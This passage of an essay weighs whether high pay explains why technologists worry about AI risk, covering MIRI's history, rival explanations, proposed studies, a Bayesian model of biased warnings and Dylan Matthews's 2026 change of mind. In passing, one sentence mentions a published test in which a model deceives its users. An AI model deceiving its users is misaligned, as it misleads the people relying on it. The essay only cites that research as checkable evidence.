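| 2025 and 2026 | About 1,100 people by September 2025; 2,203 apply to one training programme in 2026 | A nearly fifteenfold rise in Anthropic's share price |

The claim fits Yudkowsky's case especially poorly. He says that his institute, now MIRI, originally set out to build advanced AI as fast as it could, and that its main backer gave money on that understanding. In 2001 he risked his income by telling this backer that safety might have to come first.

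Attendees of the 2015 conference also had little reason to expect high pay from safety work. Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, recalls meeting Amanda Askell, who was writing a philosophy thesis, and Buck Shlegeris, then a software engineer at PayPal. Neither worked on AI safety full-time yet, but both were open to the idea that AI would matter enormously. Askell now shapes the character of Anthropic's models, and Shlegeris founded Redwood Research.

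But people who cared about AI risk in the early years could still have been partly self-interested. OpenAI paid one researcher $1.9 million in 2016, so someone who studied machine learning that year to make AI safer was also learning a valuable skill. Apart from salary, the work was attractive because it was interesting and because some people in the movement considered it the most important in the world.

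Engineers also did not need AI to justify staying in technology. According to Swarthmore College's *Software Engineer Jeff Kaufman ’08 on Effective Altruism in Practice*, Kaufman began giving away half his income in 2009. Any engineer could justify a technology job by donating as he did, but giving away half a salary cost much more than taking a paid safety job, once such jobs existed.

Timing is least informative about people who joined after 2022. Pay and interest in AI risk rose together, as they would if pay drove the interest. But AI also improved very quickly in those years, and hundreds of millions of people began using chatbots. An engineer who first took AI risk seriously in 2023 might have been responding to the salaries, the technology or both.

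### Reasons other than pay

*Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* gives a general reason to be suspicious of convenient conclusions. In its example, a man named Oliver argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When a friend says she cares more about human welfare, he argues that donating to the opera is best for that too. The best option for one purpose is usually not the best for another, so Oliver probably just likes opera. An engineer who concludes that the best job for humanity is also among the best-paid in her industry should be suspicious for the same reason.

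High pay and concern about AI risk could have a common cause. A technology powerful enough to be very dangerous is also likely to be very profitable, so companies will pay a lot for people who understand it. If AI is becoming that powerful, we should expect to find both worried engineers and rich engineers in the same field, even if none of them worried because of the money.

Technologists may also have noticed the danger first because they understand computers. That explanation is less convincing for the early years. Matthews points out that even most computer scientists didn't foresee the success of deep learning, the method behind today's AI models. Many of the people best known for worrying about AI weren't primarily computer scientists. Someone who replied to the anonymous comment about potato farming in 2017 had been surprised by how many of them were physicists. General technical knowledge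 can't have been enough, since many people had it and didn't worry.

People may also favour problems they know how to work on. A programmer finds it easier to imagine fixing a dangerous program than reforming a health ministry. Among well-paid engineers, this would produce the same pattern as the pay explanation, but it would also apply to a mathematician on a small grant.

Friends may also have recruited friends. Matthews reported in 2015 that the computer science majors had "convinced each other", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. If a movement first recruits at a few universities and technology companies, its members will tell their classmates and colleagues, many of whom will also be technologists. The cause could then spread among programmers even if working on it paid nothing.

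The 2017 reply also objected to the pay explanation on the grounds that someone who already builds AI and wants to feel good about it could hardly pick a worse belief than that AI may kill everyone, because her own work then adds to the danger. Believing that AI will cure diseases would be more comfortable. The reply added that she couldn't count on getting a job in safety research, which often requires unusual skills.

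Another commentator answered that much of what AI safety people did seemed designed to make AI work properly, not to prevent the danger. An engineer who thinks AI is dangerous can keep her job if she concludes that careful people should build it, but not if she concludes that nobody should. Pay therefore better explains which conclusion she accepts than why she started worrying. Soares and Carlsmith both think AI could destroy humanity's future, but only Carlsmith went to work for a company that builds it, possibly for good reasons.

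Convenient beliefs could become common among an AI company's staff without anyone deceiving themselves. One critic of the field argues that many people in AI safety depend on the technology industry for their living and status. The critic says their concerns may be sincere, but the industry addresses them in ways that let it keep growing, and people who want something more drastic lose influence. On this account, a frontier company can hire engineers who already think that building AI carefully is acceptable, without having to change anyone's mind, while those who disagree never apply or eventually leave.

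### What data would settle it

It would help to know how many safety workers would have had jobs in AI anyway. One writer sympathetic to the field guessed, with 80% confidence, that the share was between 25% and 65% among those who entered it for effective altruist reasons. This was not a survey result, and even an exact figure would need careful interpretation.

Suppose that of 100 such safety workers, 45 would otherwise be making AI models more capable. They would have earned technology pay without believing in AI risk, so the belief gained them little money, though it might have made them feel better about working in AI. Of the other 55, perhaps 20 would have been philosophers, teachers or civil servants on much lower pay. Money is a more plausible motive for these 20, even though they look least like the technologists in the critics' story. The other 35 might have been software engineers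 outside AI, like Dana, and whether money is a plausible motive for them depends on what each expected to earn.

The best records would show what people believed, earned and expected to earn at several points in their lives. The explanations would predict different patterns in those records.

| Explanation | Who begins to worry | When concern spreads | After every safety team rejects someone |
|---|---|---|---|
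| Pay | People who expect to earn more by working on safety | When salaries rise, even without news about AI | Concern fades |
| Understanding | People who know most about AI, whatever they earn | After technical advances | Concern stays the same |
| Suitable skills | People who can do the work, including badly paid theorists | When new kinds of useful work appear | Concern fades if no other useful work is available |
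| Friends | People who know others who worry | From one social circle to the next | Concern lasts if the friendships do |

Training programmes could easily collect some of this evidence. In summer 2026, mentors at MATS considered 189 applicants suitable, but only 126 received offers. MATS could ask all 189 how serious they think the risk is, then ask again two years later. If concern fell much further among the 63 who received no offer than among the others, that would suggest the opportunity had helped sustain it. Fellows also gain knowledge and friends, which could sustain their concern too, so the comparison would be more useful if it separated those who went on to well-paid jobs from those who went on to modestly paid ones.

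Researchers could copy the studies of advisers and litigants by giving several hundred engineers the same arguments for and against AI risk. They would tell a random half what safety jobs at frontier companies pay before presenting the arguments, and tell the rest only after they had given their opinions. If the first group rated the risk higher, the prospect of pay would have caused the difference. The experiment would measure the effect on first impressions, which may not last, but it would be better evidence than any now available.

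### People who suspected themselves

Some people have reported such a bias in their own thinking. One mathematician and computer scientist once thought AI safety would be a suitable career, but later came to think that three errors had made the risk seem more real than it was. One error came from language. People talk about a "self-driving" car as if it had intentions, but they might judge it differently if they called it "pre-driven", since engineers decided in advance how it should behave. Another was expressing probabilities as percentages, which made it feel absurd to give any risk an extremely small probability.

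The third error was motivated reasoning, driven by a desire for "cosmic significance" rather than money. This person's skills already offered wealth, enjoyment, respect and power, but preventing human extinction could also provide that significance. If this is common, well-paid technologists may be drawn to AI risk because they already have enough money and want their work to mean something. High pay would then be a background condition, and offering them less for safety work wouldn't remove the temptation.

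The same person also suggested that the chance of AI safety work being effective might be below one in 10<sup>50</sup>, in an argument that they admitted needed polishing. A number that small is very hard to justify. People can notice a bias without knowing how far to correct for it, and they can easily correct too far.

Another account describes similar attractions without regret. Its narrator had worked on global health and then animal welfare, and found both discouraging because even a very successful career would leave most of the suffering in place. AI safety seemed to offer a chance to solve nearly everything at once. A safe superintelligence could end poverty and disease, so the narrator no longer had to choose between causes. It might also save the narrator and the people they loved. One reader said this sounded like suspicious convergence. Another replied that these were reasons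 to feel motivated, which a person can enjoy after choosing a cause on better grounds.

That reply is fair, but in practice it is hard to separate a person's motives for caring about a cause from her grounds for thinking it important. Someone who finds a cause thrilling will probably read more about it, meet more people who work on it and hear more arguments in its favour. By the time she compares it with malaria, she may know much more about it than about malaria.

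These accounts show that some people who worry about AI risk have felt drawn to a conclusion because it was convenient, mostly for reasons other than pay. The accounts come from people who chose to write about themselves, and those with the strongest bias might never notice it.

### Money on both sides

Developers also have an interest in what people believe about AI. A company that sells AI models may lose sales or face stricter laws if the public thinks AI is dangerous. An organisation that exists to warn about the danger may lose donations if people stop worrying.

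Commentators argued about whether money influenced views on AI risk after the founders of Mechanize, a start-up, criticised a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The founders openly want AI to advance faster, and one reader suggested that they were engaging in motivated reasoning because they stood to make a fortune. Another pointed out that MIRI paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year, and that he and Soares might lose their jobs if they announced that the risk was low.

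Yudkowsky's defenders replied that the incentives were very unequal. If Mechanize succeeds, one of its founders could become a billionaire, while Soares could probably earn more than his MIRI salary by going back to software. That is a good reason to suspect the founders more, but it doesn't remove all suspicion of MIRI. The argument is also weaker for employees who would struggle to find equally good jobs elsewhere.

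A third commentator thought both sides were missing a larger difference between AI and other causes. They argued that people can make a good living from strong views about AI, whether they want to speed it up or stop it, but hardly anyone can from strong views about malaria or factory farming. If so, high pay would encourage technologists to think AI is important but wouldn't influence whether they think it is dangerous. That fits the original complaint about neglected global poverty better than the theory that pay rewards only people who fear AI.

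Donors can try to weaken these incentives. Yudkowsky says he once received a gift of cryptocurrency, partly so that he would have enough savings to speak freely or change his mind. He also says he has sharply changed MIRI's public mission twice, in 2001 and again in the early 2020s, when he decided that technical research wouldn't succeed in time and turned to warning the public. He kept his job both times, but both changes made the danger seem more urgent, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if he decided the danger was small.

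One of Mechanize's founders defended himself in a similar way. He had argued publicly against AI risk since at least 2023, before he planned to start a company, and he thought writing essays was a poor way to get rich. In his view, people overestimate the influence of money and underestimate that of their friends and colleagues, and he gave billionaires who support higher taxes as an example. The Anthropic employee who thought living in Berkeley mattered more than equity reached nearly the same conclusion from the other side of the debate.

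Both men had a reason to say so, since each owned stock whose influence he was playing down. A reader also objected that people engage in motivated reasoning largely to protect their self-image, and will give up a lot to do so. A founder who gives up time to defend his views may be sincere and still biased. The same applies to a safety researcher who accepts a pay cut, although the cut is reasonable evidence that money didn't attract her to the job.

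### Can a belief with selfish causes be true?

An engineer's reasons for worrying about AI do not affect whether AI is dangerous, just as fire is dangerous even though smoke alarm manufacturers profit from the fear of it. Rejecting a claim only because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy.

Motives do matter when we have to take someone's word for something. How much a warning should change our minds depends on how likely the person would be to give it if there were no danger. Let *p* be the chance a listener gives to a serious threat before the warning, *t* the chance that the speaker would warn if the threat were real, and *f* the chance that she would warn if it weren't. After the warning, the listener should put the chance of a threat at

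*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The table starts from a 10% chance and uses invented figures for four speakers.

| Speaker | Warns if the threat is real | Warns if it isn't | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has nothing to gain | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Earns more if people worry | 80% | 60% | 13% |
| Would warn in either case | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| Loses money by warning | 50% | 5% | 53% |

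A warning from a completely biased speaker leaves the estimate at 10%, because it isn't evidence for or against the danger. A critic who proved that pay had shaped every engineer's opinion would therefore have shown only that those opinions should be ignored. The last speaker is the most persuasive, because she would rarely give up money to raise a false alarm. The formula also applies to an executive who says that AI is safe, whose reassurance should count for less if he profits from it.

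Many warnings are weaker evidence than they seem when the people giving them share an incentive. If 500 engineers at one company warn about AI, and all of them own its stock and regularly talk to each other, the 500th warning adds very little to the first few. Warnings from a physicist, a civil servant and a retired professor may be stronger evidence.

A researcher's financial interests matter less when she offers arguments and experiments, because other people can check them. If she publishes a test in which a model deceives its users, a rival can repeat the test without knowing what she earns. A claim that superintelligence has a 10% chance of destroying humanity is much harder to check, so most listeners have to rely on somebody's judgement. The people with the best information often own stock in AI companies or work for groups that campaign against those companies.

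### Dylan Matthews changes his mind

In April 2026, eleven years after his report from the Google campus, Matthews wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" he had been wrong. He had feared that speculation about a technology that didn't exist would distract a movement that could help the world's poorest people. The technology then arrived, and several people he had met at the conference did important work on it. Chris Olah, for example, helped found the field that studies how AI models work internally.

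He says two habits misled him. He assumed that if AI were so important, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it, and he distrusted any argument that required many leaps of imagination. He now has much more trust in the people who predicted powerful AI, partly because some have forecast recent events well. He says the predictions Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made in late 2024 about AI in 2025 were very accurate, except that they mostly underestimated how much money AI companies would earn. In 2015, Wildeford had wanted far more effective altruists to earn to give.

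Matthews concedes only that he was wrong to dismiss the possibility that AI would be hugely important. He does not count disagreeing with any particular estimate of its dangers as an error, and he notes that the people he praises disagree with one another about those dangers. He still doubts that the economy will soon grow by 30% a year, and he cites the Extropians, an earlier group of technological optimists, as a case where speculation about the future went badly wrong.

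Matthews also doesn't return to his old charge that the movement's ideas reflected its members' "class position and interests". The success of AI doesn't directly answer that charge, which was about why people believed in AI risk. But if a small group foresaw something that most experts missed, it becomes more likely that they had found good arguments. People who loved computers would probably have predicted a great future for computers anyway, though, and we can't tell from one success which explanation is right. Matthews also names people whose bets succeeded, and says less about anyone at the conference whose predictions failed.

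Readers disagreed about what followed from this. One, who had expected AI to come to nothing, now thought the safety community had been right about its progress, or even too cautious in predicting it. This reader sided with Matthews for that reason, whether or not the community had reduced the risk. Another doubted that the community had made AI any safer, since companies would have wanted reliable products anyway. A third raised the possibility that early warnings had excited future AI executives and started the race sooner, in which case the people who gave them could have done more harm than good, despite being right about AI's importance.

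Matthews left journalism and now works for Coefficient Giving, the main funder of AI safety, as he disclosed in the post. By the standard critics apply to engineers, his new opinion should be trusted less than his old one because his employer now shares his view. But readers can check his main evidence for themselves by comparing the AI models of 2015 with those of 2026.
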